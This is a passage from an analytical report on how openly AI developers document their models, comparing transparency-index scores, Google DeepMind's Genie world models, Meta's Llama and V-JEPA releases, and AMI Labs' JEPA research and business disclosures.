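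Companies that didn't write their own reports seem less open, but that probably explains only part of the gap in full scores. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something public by nature, such as downloadable weights or terms of use, which the researchers could find without the companies' help. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5, a much smaller difference than in the full scores. Much of the rest of the gap is probably due to the effort of writing a report.

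The strongest evidence of a real decline comes from cases where Wan and colleagues compared the same company's answers on the same point in 2024 and 2025:

- AI21 Labs had disclosed a training set of 1.2 trillion tokens and training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP. In 2025 it disclosed neither.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. In 2025 it named nobody.
- Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips.
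- Mistral's flagship in 2024 was an open-weight model, Mistral 7B. Its 2025 flagship, Medium 3, was closed.

These cases vary in strength. AI21 stopped disclosing its data size, which is a plain loss of information. Meta's change looks worse in the index than it is, since chip-hours are more useful than a chip count for estimating training compute. But Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 and did not publish one for Llama 4. Mistral's case partly reflects which of its models counted as the flagship, though Mistral chose to keep that model closed.

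According to the researchers' participation data, Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain some of its 37-point drop. Anthropic also stopped writing its own report and lost only 5 points, but it engaged closely with the researchers when they sent it the draft scores. OpenAI and Meta wrote their own reports in both years, so their drops need another explanation, such as harder questions or less disclosure.

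The six companies included in all three editions scored about 7 points higher on average in 2025 than in 2023, but their scores moved in different directions. AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Amazon 27, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23. Among the six, Meta fell from first to last and OpenAI from second to fifth. These figures are also rough because the questions changed, but they don't show an industry-wide decline in openness.

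### Why IBM discloses and Google does not

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's legal risks, so it has reason to ask where the training data came from. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, Heiko Ludwig, who manages the data platforms for Granite, described the company's pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made". But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39, so having business customers isn't enough to make a company open.

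Companies gave the researchers different reasons for withholding information. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google worried that details of its training data would help people poison it by planting harmful material where the company would collect it. It also argued that if it disclosed its compute, competitors could combine the number of FLOP with the parameter count and a summary of the training data to work out its methods, and attackers could use the same details to look for security weaknesses. Lawsuits are probably another reason companies keep data sources private. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

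Wan and colleagues conclude that openness is largely a company's choice, since IBM disclosed every input they asked about. IBM may have had less to lose, though. It estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. Its example shows that a developer can answer all these questions and stay in business, but it can't show what the answers would cost Google, whose rivals are trying to build the most capable model in the world. (Stanford's AI institute, which houses the index, has partnerships with both IBM and Google. The researchers state that these did not affect the scores.)

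### No world-model company among the 13

None of the 13 companies specialises in world models. Google and Meta have built some, such as Genie and V-JEPA, but the index scored the two companies on Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 instead. Nvidia, which also develops world models, declined to take part. The index therefore can't show whether world-model developers are more secretive than language-model developers. It also can't show how open the early language-model developers were, because it began in October 2023, after the GPT-4 report.

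In July 2026, Stanford CRFM still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest. Wan and colleagues published the same edition in a journal in 2026. Its scores predate the training-data summaries that EU law now requires, such as OpenAI's for Astra. The researchers had expected this law to raise scores on training data starting in 2026.

World-model developers can still be compared with these companies item by item. The table shows how many companies earned the point for each item close to the four headings used here. The index has no indicators for prices or revenue. Some companies disclosed items under each heading and others did not, so the group as a whole has partly published the information under each one.

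| Heading | Item | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Amount | 5 |
| | Main sources of licensed data | 1 |
| Architecture and compute | Detailed description of the architecture | 5 |
| | Compute for the final training run | 2 |
| Commercial details | Plans for future models or products | 9 |
| Safety | Results of risk evaluations at release | 4 |
| | List of safeguards added in later training | 8 |

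## From Genie 1 to Genie 3 at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini family of language models and the Genie series of world models, which are interactive video models. It announced Genie 1 in February 2024, Genie 2 in December 2024 and Genie 3 in August 2025. Comparing the three shows how disclosure changed for one type of model, and a comparison with Gemini shows whether the company discloses different things about its world models and language models.

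### How Genie 1 infers the player's actions

A recording of a video game shows what happened on the screen, but not which buttons the player pressed. A world model needs the action to predict its result. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-part model that infers the missing actions from the footage.

The **video tokenizer** cuts each frame into patches four pixels wide and assigns each patch one of 1,024 learned codes, which turns the frame into a grid of whole numbers. It also uses earlier frames when assigning codes, so the codes can carry information about movement.

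The **latent action model** infers what the player did between one frame and the next. ("Latent" means that nobody recorded the action.) It consists of two networks that learn together:

1. The encoder receives all the frames so far and the next frame. It has to sum up the latest change by choosing one of only eight codes.
2. The decoder receives the frames so far and the chosen codes, but not the next frame. It has to reconstruct that frame.
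3. Training adjusts both networks to bring the reconstruction closer to the real frame.

A code chosen from eight options carries only three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture. But the decoder can predict most of the next frame without the code, because the background stays put and a falling character keeps falling. The code is most useful for conveying what the decoder can't predict, such as whether the player will press "jump". Bruce and colleagues found that the same code had the same effect, such as left, right, jump or no movement, in different scenes.

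The **dynamics model** generates the game and has 10.1 billion of Genie 1's 10.7 billion parameters. During training, it receives the frame tokens and the action codes. Training hides a random share of the frame tokens, at least half, and the model learns to fill them in.

The player supplies a picture and picks a number from 0 to 7. The dynamics model fills in the tokens of the next frame over 25 rounds, and the tokenizer's decoder turns them into pixels. The player has to learn what each number does by trying it.

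This training doesn't force each code to stand for a button, since an enemy's movement also changes the picture. Bruce and colleagues therefore tested the codes on CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly not in Genie's training data. They used the latent action model to label recordings of an expert player, then trained an agent to imitate those labels. With as few as 200 examples of real button presses to translate the codes, the agent scored as well as one trained entirely on real actions.

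### Figures that readers can check

DeepMind built Genie 1's training set from public internet videos with titles about 2D platform games. The title or description also had to contain a word such as "speedrun" or "playthrough", and the title could not contain words such as "movie" or "unboxing". These filters produced 55 million 16-second clips, or about 244,000 hours.

Many clips were poor quality, showing menu screens or streamers' faces. The team rated 10,000 videos by hand, which took about ten hours in total, and trained a small classifier on the best and worst of them. They used it to cut the set to 6.8 million clips, about 30,000 hours. A small test model trained on this eighth of the footage produced better video than one trained on all of it.

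The total number of training tokens that Bruce and colleagues report matches their other figures. A frame of 160 by 90 pixels has 40 patches across and 23 down, if the last half-row counts as a whole one, which makes 920 tokens. Training took 125,000 steps, each using 512 sequences of 16 frames, for a total of 942 billion tokens. The paper also reports the hardware, 256 of Google's TPU v5p chips, and the training compute of the dynamics model, 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is about a fifth of the estimate for GPT-3.

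Google DeepMind did not release Genie 1's weights, its training dataset or even examples from the dataset. It wanted to engage further with researchers and the video game community first, so that any later release would be "respectful, safe and responsible". "Genie: Generative Interactive Environments" does not name the video sites, channels or games the footage came from. It describes the videos as "publicly available", which means that anyone could watch them but does not establish that Google DeepMind had a licence to train on them.

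Genie 1's disclosure resembles GPT-3's, and the paper was detailed enough for others to build on. Its appendix describes a small version that researchers can train on a single mid-range chip in under a week. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) presents GenieRedux, an outside team's rebuild that closely follows the published specifications. The team also made a variant that receives the agent's real actions, which avoids errors from inferring them.

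### The announcements of Genie 2 and Genie 3

DeepMind announced Genie 2 on the web ten months later. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) outlines the design. An autoencoder compresses each video frame, and a large transformer predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the player's action. It does this by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in steps. A technique called classifier-free guidance strengthens the action's influence on the result.

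The Genie 2 announcement gives enough detail for a specialist to recognise the type of model but not to rebuild it, because it omits the model's size, layers and training settings. It describes the data only as "a large-scale video dataset".

Parker-Holder and colleagues disclosed that their Genie 2 demonstration videos came from a base model, and that the version people could play in real time produced worse pictures. They reported that Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, but that most examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. They also published outtakes, including one in which a ghost appeared in a garden while the player did nothing.

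*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) disclosed even less about how the model works. It said that the model generates video frame by frame and does not rely on an explicit 3D representation, but did not name the type of network or mention training data. Its comparison table covers features such as control, resolution and response time.

| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Paper with appendices | Web announcement | Web announcement |
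| Training data | About 30,000 hours of 2D platform games | "Large-scale video dataset" | Not given |
| Parameters | 10.7 billion | Not given | Not given |
| Training compute | 6.6 × 10²² FLOP for the dynamics model | Not given | Not given |
| Design | Detailed enough to rebuild | Outline | Frame-by-frame generation |
| Speed | About 1 frame per second | Real time at reduced quality | 24 frames per second |
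| Memory or duration | Memory of 16 frames | Consistent for up to a minute | A few minutes, with about a minute of visual memory |

Parker-Holder told heise online in *Like 2021 with LLMs* that Genie is "more of a language model than a classic video model", because classic video generators produce a whole clip at once. He and Fruchter also discussed the architecture in the *Genie 3* episode of The TWIML AI Podcast, so interviews may contain design details that the announcement lacks.

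In the heise interview, the team compared the state of world models with that of language models in 2021. By then, OpenAI had published GPT-3's size and data sources, whereas DeepMind's announcement of Genie 3 gives neither.

### Project Genie and Genie 4

DeepMind first gave Genie 3 to a small group of academics and creators. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced wider access on 29 January 2026, through a web app for adult subscribers to Google AI Ultra in the United States. The app combines Genie 3 with Gemini and an image model, Nano Banana Pro. At first it limited each world to 60 seconds and left out some features, such as changing the weather while exploring.

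Neither this post nor Google DeepMind's product page, *Create your own worlds*, names a paper or model card for Genie 3. A card may still exist, since *Google DeepMind Genie 3*, a blog post by Dora at the AI company WaveSpeed, lists "the model card" among the materials for a technical analysis, along with demonstrations and community recreations.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next model on 27 October 2026. The model generates sound as well as video and reached AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November. Developers gained access the next day, according to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026).

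Genie 4 also relies more heavily on Gemini. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that Gemini Omni grounds the simulation in how the real world looks and behaves, while Gemini reasoning models help keep the scene coherent. A document about Genie 4 alone would therefore describe only part of the system. If a character said something harmful, for example, an outsider would need to know which model produced the line and which safeguards applied to it.

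### How missing details lead to confusion

Tran's primer describes Genie 3 as working out actions from unlabelled video. Genie 1 learned this way, and Tran may be right about Genie 3, but DeepMind's announcements do not confirm it for Genie 2 or Genie 3. Genie 2 responds to keyboard and mouse controls, so its developers must have connected those controls to changes on the screen. They could have inferred the actions first and matched them to keys later, or used some footage with recorded key presses.

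Whether Genie 3 can infer actions from video affects estimates of how much data a company needs. If it can, almost any video could help train it. If it also needs recorded controls, access to the games or machines that produce them becomes a much larger advantage.

Even the time limits are hard to compare. The Indian Express reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit, but DeepMind had described Genie 3 as consistent for several minutes. The newspaper may have meant Genie 3's visual memory or the original session limit in Project Genie, both of which are one minute.

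Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) cites the official model page, which gives a different figure of about one minute of continuous use for Genie 4. Google had meanwhile extended Genie 3 sessions to three minutes, so the older model allows longer exploration. A model card with separate entries for memory, consistency and session length would prevent much of this confusion.

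### Is Gemini any more open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gave Google no points for basic information about Gemini 2.5. Genie 3's announcement would not earn the point for basic properties either, because it doesn't state the model's size.

Google has not consistently disclosed less about the architecture of its world models than about that of its language models. It published far more architectural detail on Genie 1, a world model, than it gave the index on Gemini 2.5. For Genie 3, it published about as little as for Gemini 2.5. Genie 3 does seem to lag behind Gemini 2.5 in standard documentation. Google answered the index's questions about Gemini 2.5, including those on risks and use, but no comparable questionnaire exists for Genie 3.

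Google publishes model cards for some of its other visual models. The *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 May, eleven weeks before the Genie 3 announcement, and identifies the image generator as a latent diffusion model.

Genie 3's announcement covers limitations, one of the usual parts of a model card, quite well. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list five: a restricted range of actions, difficulty with several independent characters, inaccurate depictions of real places, poorly rendered text and short sessions. They do not describe specific ways to mitigate the risks.

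### Why did DeepMind disclose less after Genie 1?

Neither company culture nor a new team can explain the change by itself. Six people share lead credit for the Genie 1 paper. Five of them are also authors on the Genie 2 announcement, and the sixth, Ashley Edwards, is acknowledged there as a past contributor.

Genie 1 was purely a research project and had the most detailed documentation of the three, while Genie 2 was also research and had very little. The distinction between a research prototype and a product therefore doesn't explain the difference between those two, but it may explain why Imagen 4 had a model card and Genie 3's public pages name none. Google writes these cards for developers, and it offered Genie 3 first to selected testers and then to subscribers. Developers can now build Genie 4 into their own products, so that reason does not apply to it.

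Concern about misuse is a good reason to restrict access to a realistic simulator but, as with OpenAI, a weak reason to withhold details of the training data. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that Genie 3's "open-ended and real-time capabilities" created new safety challenges, but did not name them. If risk were the main concern, DeepMind would probably have disclosed more about its safeguards, even if it kept the technical details private.

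Competition fits the pattern better. GenieRedux showed that outsiders could use the first paper to build a similar system, and the commercial field has since become crowded. Parker-Holder told heise online that he expects a few major players to shape the market. DeepMind does not cite competition in its Genie announcements as a reason for omitting details, but Google cited it to the index's researchers as its reason for withholding Gemini's training compute.

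The legal risks of using other people's videos may have added to the silence about data. Footage of a commercial game can involve the rights of the studio and of the person who recorded it, and the Genie 1 paper mentions the video game community in explaining why no examples were released. Google has been more open about Street View, its own collection of street photographs, which Genie 3 can use as a starting point for a world. However, Google has not said in these documents that it trained Genie 3 on Street View. Legal risk also does not explain why DeepMind withheld the parameter count.

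Competition is probably the main reason Google DeepMind withheld details, because it would explain the omissions about both data and design. The evidence is circumstantial, however, and legal advice alone could have led the company to withhold the data details.

### Safety, access and what users can verify

DeepMind's main concrete safety measure for Genie 3 was to limit access. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that the small preview would help them understand the risks and find suitable ways to reduce them. They had also worked with DeepMind's Responsible Development & Innovation Team but published no test results from that work.

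When Google opened Genie 3 to subscribers, Rivas and colleagues included a section on building responsibly. It lists three weaknesses, all concerning quality rather than misuse: unrealistic worlds, unreliable control of characters and the 60-second limit. The product page repeats the earlier statement about new safety challenges without adding what DeepMind learned from the preview.

Subscribers can check some claims themselves, such as those about picture quality, session length and whether a building looks the same when they return to it. Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford, tried Genie 3 with a scene of the Dust Bowl, the American drought of the 1930s. For about 30 seconds, the lighting and architecture were convincing enough that a casual viewer could have mistaken the scene for a real place, but then the textures and shapes deteriorated.

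Starling Lab was more worried about the scene's origin. It found "no seam, no visual indicator, no metadata" to separate what came from the source photograph from what Genie 3 had generated, so a viewer could mistake generated surroundings for historical evidence. However, the test would not have revealed a watermark hidden in the pixels, because finding one requires a detector.

La Nación's *Google DeepMind presentó Genie 4, su nuevo motor de simulación de mundos* reports that all Genie 4 output carries SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. The watermark helps people with a detector recognise generated footage, but it does not mark which parts of a scene came from a real photograph. NewsBricks' *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 With Interactive Simulations* says that DeepMind also reports internal safety evaluations and safeguards against harmful content. Outsiders would need the methods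 and results to judge those evaluations and safeguards.

Users also cannot check how well Genie 3 works for training other AI systems. DeepMind tested this with SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in virtual worlds, but the announcement includes only examples, without a success rate. Subscribers can see that Genie 3 produces a plausible warehouse, but determining whether an agent trained there would perform better in a real one requires controlled experiments.

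The grades below are based on Genie 3's announcement, its product page, the Project Genie post and the heise interview. In these sources, DeepMind has withheld the training data and published only part of the information under the other three headings. The items in the last column count as withheld, but the model card that Dora mentions, or another Google document, may supply them.

| Heading | Published | Partly published | Absent from these documents |
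|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | None | None | Sources, amount, licences, filtering |
| Architecture and compute | None | Design (frame-by-frame generation) | Parameters, training hardware, training compute |
| Commercial details | None | Prices (access through a named subscription), customers (Waymo, a sister company), product plans (more countries, without a date) | Revenue |
| Safety | None | Safeguards (limited access) | Evaluations, incidents |

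## From Meta's open research to AMI Labs

Meta has built both language models and world models, so the two can again be compared within one company. Yann LeCun spent twelve years there as a senior AI scientist and left at the end of 2025 to co-found AMI Labs, which builds only world models. Some colleagues followed him. Comparing their work at both companies can show whether researchers who published freely at a large company still do so at a startup.

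### Llama: more open weights, less about the data

The paper on Meta's first LLaMA models, published in February 2023, lists seven data sources and each one's share of the training mix. Filtered text from Common Crawl made up 67%, and C4, a cleaned version of the same archive, another 15%. GitHub code, Wikipedia and books made up 4.5% each, scientific preprints 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. The largest model had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

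OpenAI had identified GPT-3's book collections only as Books1 and Books2. Meta named Books3, a dataset that outsiders could inspect and that contained many copyrighted books. Authors who sued Meta in July 2023 relied on the Books3 entry in Meta's table of training data.

Meta released the weights more cautiously, offering them under a non-commercial licence to researchers who applied, but somebody leaked them online about a week later.

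Meta reversed both choices with Llama 2 in July 2023. Almost anyone could download the weights and use them commercially, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence. But the Llama 2 paper names no datasets. It says only that the model was trained on 2 trillion tokens from a new mix of publicly available sources, with nothing from Meta's own products. The lawsuit began that same month, so it can't by itself explain the change, but it shows the legal risk of naming sources.

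LeCun has since said he fought to make Llama 2 open source, according to French Tech Journal, a news site that follows AMI Labs. Meta disclosed less after Llama 2, which partly explains its fall in the transparency index. In 2026 it released Muse Spark and then Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model.

### V-JEPA 2 and its licences

Meta was more open about its world models during the same years. It released the first V-JEPA in February 2024 under a non-commercial licence. The announcement, *V-JEPA* (2024), called the model a step toward LeCun's vision of "advanced machine intelligence (AMI)", the phrase that later became the name of his company.

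Meta released the code and trained checkpoints for V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the code under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. The paper names the datasets that make up the million hours of video. The largest version of the encoder has about a billion parameters. The 62 hours of robot recordings come from DROID, a public collection in which people steer robot arms through everyday tasks.

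Two of the named video datasets, HowTo100M and YT-Temporal-1B, consist of YouTube videos. Outsiders can therefore find out where this footage came from, which is impossible for any version of Genie, but they can't find out whether the videos' creators had agreed to this use.

Meta restricts some of its releases more than others. It offers *jepa-wms*, a later set of JEPA planning models, on Hugging Face for non-commercial use only. A startup could study those models but not build a product on them.

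### How a JEPA learns

A JEPA predicts vectors instead of pixels, so it can ignore details such as the moving leaves in Quanta Magazine's example of a suburban street. A network called an encoder produces the vectors. Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026), in *LeVJEPA*, summarise how V-JEPA learns:

1. Training hides blocks of a video clip. Each block stays in the same place from the first frame to the last, so the model can't copy the answer from a neighbouring frame.
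2. The encoder turns the visible parts into vectors.
3. A second encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the target vectors for the hidden blocks.
4. A smaller network, the predictor, estimates those vectors from the visible parts. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to bring the estimates closer to the targets.

This procedure is vulnerable to collapse, in which the encoder produces the same vector for every video. The predictor is then always right, but the model has learned nothing. V-JEPA guards against collapse by setting the second encoder's weights to a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights, rather than training them directly.

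Kuhn and colleagues replace this arrangement with a single encoder and a statistical test called SIGReg. The test projects a batch of vectors onto many random directions and penalises the model when the values along a direction don't follow a bell curve. Identical vectors fail the test because they have no spread. Balestriero and LeCun introduced SIGReg in 2025, and AMI's researchers have used it in several of their papers.

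### From prediction to planning

At this stage, the model has learned from video but has never received an action. To control a robot arm, Meta froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor on robot recordings. The predictor receives the arm's position, a command and the vectors for the current camera frame, and predicts the vectors for the next frame.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, describe how such a model plans. An operator supplies a photograph of the desired result, for example a cup on a shelf, and the encoder turns it into a goal vector. The planner then searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is closest to that goal:

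- best actions = the sequence that minimises ‖predicted final vector − goal vector‖

The planner starts with many random sequences. It runs each one through the predictor, keeps those that end nearest the goal, draws new sequences that resemble them and repeats the process. The robot usually carries out only the beginning of the best plan, then takes a new picture and plans again, so one wrong prediction doesn't spoil the whole task.

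Someone repeating such an experiment therefore needs, in addition to the network's design, the encoder's weights or the means to train an encoder, robot recordings that include the actions, and the settings for training and for the planner. They also need the same kind of robot, with its cameras in similar positions.

Zholus and colleagues found that their world model improved predictably with scale when it used the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, but not when it used the V-JEPA 2 encoder. Their models also planned poorly around an obstacle until they were trained to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. Someone trying to replicate the work from only an outline of the method could easily miss either of these small choices.

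An independent developer has used Meta's releases to fill a gap in the published code for HWM, a method that adds a second, longer-range planner to an existing world model. A research team including LeCun published HWM in April 2026 and tested it on three models, but the official code, *HWM_PLDM*, covers only one. For *vjepa2-hwm*, the developer rebuilt the missing planner for V-JEPA 2 using Meta's code and the public DROID recordings. The predictor has about 300 million parameters and exactly the architecture in Meta's repository.

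### RoboJEPA belongs to Meta

Meta has kept publishing this kind of work since LeCun left. RoboJEPA, dated 8 October 2026, is the most completely documented world model in this section. Zholus and colleagues trained versions with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets. The paper lists the hours of video for each group of datasets, and these add up to the stated total of 15,022. More than half of the video comes from one collection, AgiBot World. Training compute ranged from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 9.5 × 10²² FLOP. The team says it is releasing every checkpoint and the code for training the models and running them on robots.

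It also reports weak results. On a real robot arm, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts and lifted one in 50%, but picked one up and placed it elsewhere in only 27%. π0.5, a rival system that takes instructions in words, succeeded at that last task in 53% of attempts but never succeeded at lifting. Zholus and colleagues caution that the two systems are not directly comparable, partly because they receive their goals in different forms.

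RoboJEPA is Meta's disclosure, not AMI's, although French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) presented it as AMI's work and called its main claim AMI's most exposed public bet. The paper lists Meta's research lab, FAIR, and three Montreal institutions as affiliations, but not AMI, and the code is in Meta's repository. The confusion is understandable because Mahmoud Assran, one of the paper's senior authors, has joined AMI as a founding scientist, according to the same article. His move may bring the knowledge behind RoboJEPA to AMI.

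### What AMI promised

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Several reports described this as one of the largest seed rounds (first major investments in a company) ever. Metavert's *AMI Labs* puts the company's value before the investment at $3.5 billion. The backers include Nvidia, Toyota Ventures and the Singaporean state investor Temasek.

On its website, AMI commits to working with academic researchers "via open publications and open source". It does not specify how much it will release or when, and journalists have interpreted the commitment differently. VKTR wrote that AMI would publish its findings and release substantial portions of its code. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that AMI would open-source some of its technology. Neither account commits AMI to releasing weights or training data.

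In an interview for the article *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*, LeCun argued for openness on political grounds, saying that AI is too powerful for a few private companies to control. If that is his reason, releasing model weights would matter more than publishing papers.

### Which papers are AMI's?

AMI's researchers have published steadily since the company was founded, but it's hard to say how much of the work is AMI's own. LeCun is AMI's executive chairman and a professor at New York University, according to the biography in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*. Many of his co-authors have two employers or are doctoral students with a position at AMI. Some projects started before the company existed or before their authors joined it.

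Mila's *Yann Lecun* page lists EB-JEPA, an open-source library of JEPA code. AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat is one of its authors, but that alone doesn't make the library a disclosure by AMI. Others in the group, such as Tushar Nagarajan, still gave Meta as their employer months later.

The affiliations listed on Kuhn and colleagues' LeVJEPA paper show that it is mainly university and hospital research. Its first author works at the German Cancer Research Center, and three of the seven authors list AMI as an affiliation. They report that LeVJEPA matches or beats V-JEPA 2 with 5.6 to 20.8 times less training compute. However, they compared it with versions of V-JEPA 2 that they had retrained on a much smaller set of videos, so the result doesn't show that LeVJEPA would beat Meta's full model. LeVJEPA is also only an encoder, so it would need a predictor to plan.

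AMI has a larger part in Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), *LpWM*, with five of the six authors listing it as an affiliation. They trained a JEPA whose vectors are mostly zeros. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, these vectors let simpler predictors plan successfully, with gains of up to 57 percentage points over ordinary vectors. The advantage disappeared with the most powerful predictors.

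*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of AMI's own research because all five authors list AMI as an affiliation, though only Rabbat lists no other. First author Wancong Zhang, a doctoral student at New York University, became a research intern at AMI in May, French Tech Journal reports. He had already led the work on HWM.

| Work | Affiliations | Data | Model size | Released | Main result |
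|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues, LeVJEPA, August 2026 | Led from a German cancer research centre; 3 of 7 authors list AMI | Public video datasets | Small, base and large encoders | Code and weights | Similar accuracy to a retrained V-JEPA 2 with far less compute |
| Kuang and colleagues, LpWM, August 2026 | 5 of 6 authors list AMI, most with a university | Two simulated tasks | Predictors of 0.3 to 822 million parameters | Code | Up to 57 points more planning success with simpler predictors |
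| Zhang and colleagues, H-JEPA, October 2026 | All 5 authors list AMI, four with another institution | Four simulated tasks and DROID | Layer sizes, no total | Code | Success in a simulated maze up from 18% to 73% |
| Zholus and colleagues, RoboJEPA, October 2026 | Meta and Montreal institutions | 23 public datasets, 15,022 hours of video | 22 million to 8 billion parameters | Code and weights | 67% success at grasping on a real robot |

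### How H-JEPA got from 18% to 73%

The main result comes from Visual AntMaze, a simulation in which a four-legged "ant" has to reach a given place in a maze. An ordinary JEPA plans the whole journey in a single vector space that encodes both the ant's location and the position of every leg. The legs move back and forth many times while the ant's location hardly changes, so two vectors can be far apart even when the ant is in nearly the same place. This makes distance to the goal vector a poor measure of progress.

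H-JEPA stacks several JEPAs. Each level takes the vectors from the level below as input and predicts over steps twice as long. Since nobody can predict the exact pose of the ant's legs far in advance, the higher levels learn to drop it and keep the ant's location. The top level plans a rough route, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below. The bottom level works out the leg movements.

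The planner attempted 50 tasks with each of three separately trained models. The ordinary JEPA's 18% success rate corresponds to 27 of these 150 attempts, and the three-level planner's 73% corresponds to 110. The three-level planner also used less computation.

The improvement doesn't continue with every added level or appear in every task. In the maze, two levels reached 39% and four levels 63%. In the block-pushing task, the three-level model did badly. Zhang, Terver and colleagues think this is probably because the recordings are short. Each training example for three levels needs a longer stretch of recording, so the model could use only 58% as many examples as the ordinary JEPA.

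For the DROID recordings, the researchers compared the movements H-JEPA planned with those of the human operator in 16 clips. They did not test H-JEPA on a physical robot, but they name this as the next step.

A specialist could repeat most of this work. The paper gives the number of recordings, the width and depth of the networks, the learning rates, the planner's settings and the random seeds. It names the type of chip, Nvidia's H200, but its description of the training doesn't include the number used. Its first page links to code but not to weights. This matters less than it would for V-JEPA 2, because the single-level model at the base of H-JEPA has roughly 15 million parameters in its standard version and trains on one chip in a few hours. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a paper on faster planning with hierarchical JEPAs, cited H-JEPA a month after it appeared.

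### What AMI says about products

AMI Labs discloses much less about its business. In June 2026 its website listed industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as fields of application, but named no product, customer, price or launch date.

AMI Labs plans to license its technology to industry partners, according to TechCrunch's *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup*. French Tech Journal lists an announced partnership with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on physical and industrial AI. LeCun also said in the March interview that he was discussing a collaboration with Meta, which had not invested in AMI, and that AMI's models could one day power assistants in Meta's smart glasses. None of these possible uses is available as a product yet.

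Statements about timing are just as vague. SiliconANGLE reported that LeCun told Wired AMI would release its first models "quickly", while VKTR described a research timeline measured in years. Both could be true if he meant research models, but a customer deciding whether to wait for AMI would need to know which kind of model he meant.

AMI has also applied for at least 11 trademarks in France. One filing covers AI software, research, cloud platforms and business services, according to French Tech Journal. Companies often reserve names for more products and services than they intend to sell, so the filing is weak evidence of AMI's plans.

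### From research paper to product

AMI's papers give a fair idea of its technical direction. AMI promises on its website that its models will ignore unpredictable details and plan sequences of actions, and H-JEPA does both in simulation. AMI's first product will probably be related to this research.

These papers reveal much less about the product itself. A system for controlling a factory would need data from factories, and none of them contains any. AMI might obtain such data from partners under contracts that forbid it to publish the details. It could then publish every training method and still keep secret the data, which competitors would find the hardest part of the system to copy.

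Results from small models also can't show what a large one will do. In Zholus and colleagues' tests, no model succeeded at pushing an object toward a target until training compute reached about 10²² FLOP. Tests of only the smaller models might have led someone to conclude that the method couldn't learn the task. Similarly, a risk could go unnoticed until a company trains its commercial model.

Openness at the research stage does not guarantee openness later. Google DeepMind described Genie 1 in enough detail for others to rebuild it, but disclosed very little about Genie 3. AMI's record so far covers only the research stage, when DeepMind was also open.

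The research can still help outsiders ask better questions about a future product. AMI says on its website that its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails", which presumably means the planner would reject actions it predicts would have dangerous results. But H-JEPA's higher levels discard things that move quickly and unpredictably. In one test, they discarded a dot that wandered on its own and sometimes jumped to another place. If a robot's guardrail worked only at a high level, it might miss a person's hand for the same reason. The lower levels keep this information, so a customer should ask which level the guardrail works at.

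### The case for saying little before there is a product

AMI has some good reasons to keep quiet about its plans. It cannot publish prices or incident reports for a product that doesn't exist. A launch date would be a guess, since nobody knows when, or whether, the research will work on real machines. A manufacturer that relied on that guess could lose money. AMI also has far fewer resources than Google or Meta, and if it named the industrial process it was working on, a larger competitor could approach the same factories.

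These reasons apply to product plans and customers, but they are weaker for training data, which a company collects long before it sells anything. AMI's list of fields includes healthcare and wearable devices, and recordings from either could show patients, or passers-by who never agreed to take part. Those people need to know about the recording when it happens, not when the product launches. AMI could explain what kinds of data it collects, and under what rules, without naming a partner or a product. The law may eventually require it to do so, though it isn't clear which disclosure laws cover a JEPA.

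A company also has less reason to stay silent about claims it has already made. AMI describes its systems as "controllable and safe" while it recruits staff and seeks partners. It could explain what it means by those words, and how it plans to test the claim, before it has a finished product.

The researchers who moved from Meta to AMI still write papers about as detailed as the ones they wrote at Meta, though Meta's RoboJEPA comes with weights and H-JEPA's front page offers only code. This report grades RoboJEPA as at least partly published both on training data and on architecture and compute. Meta disclosed less about its language models' training data after the first LLaMA, so its world models are better documented than its language models.

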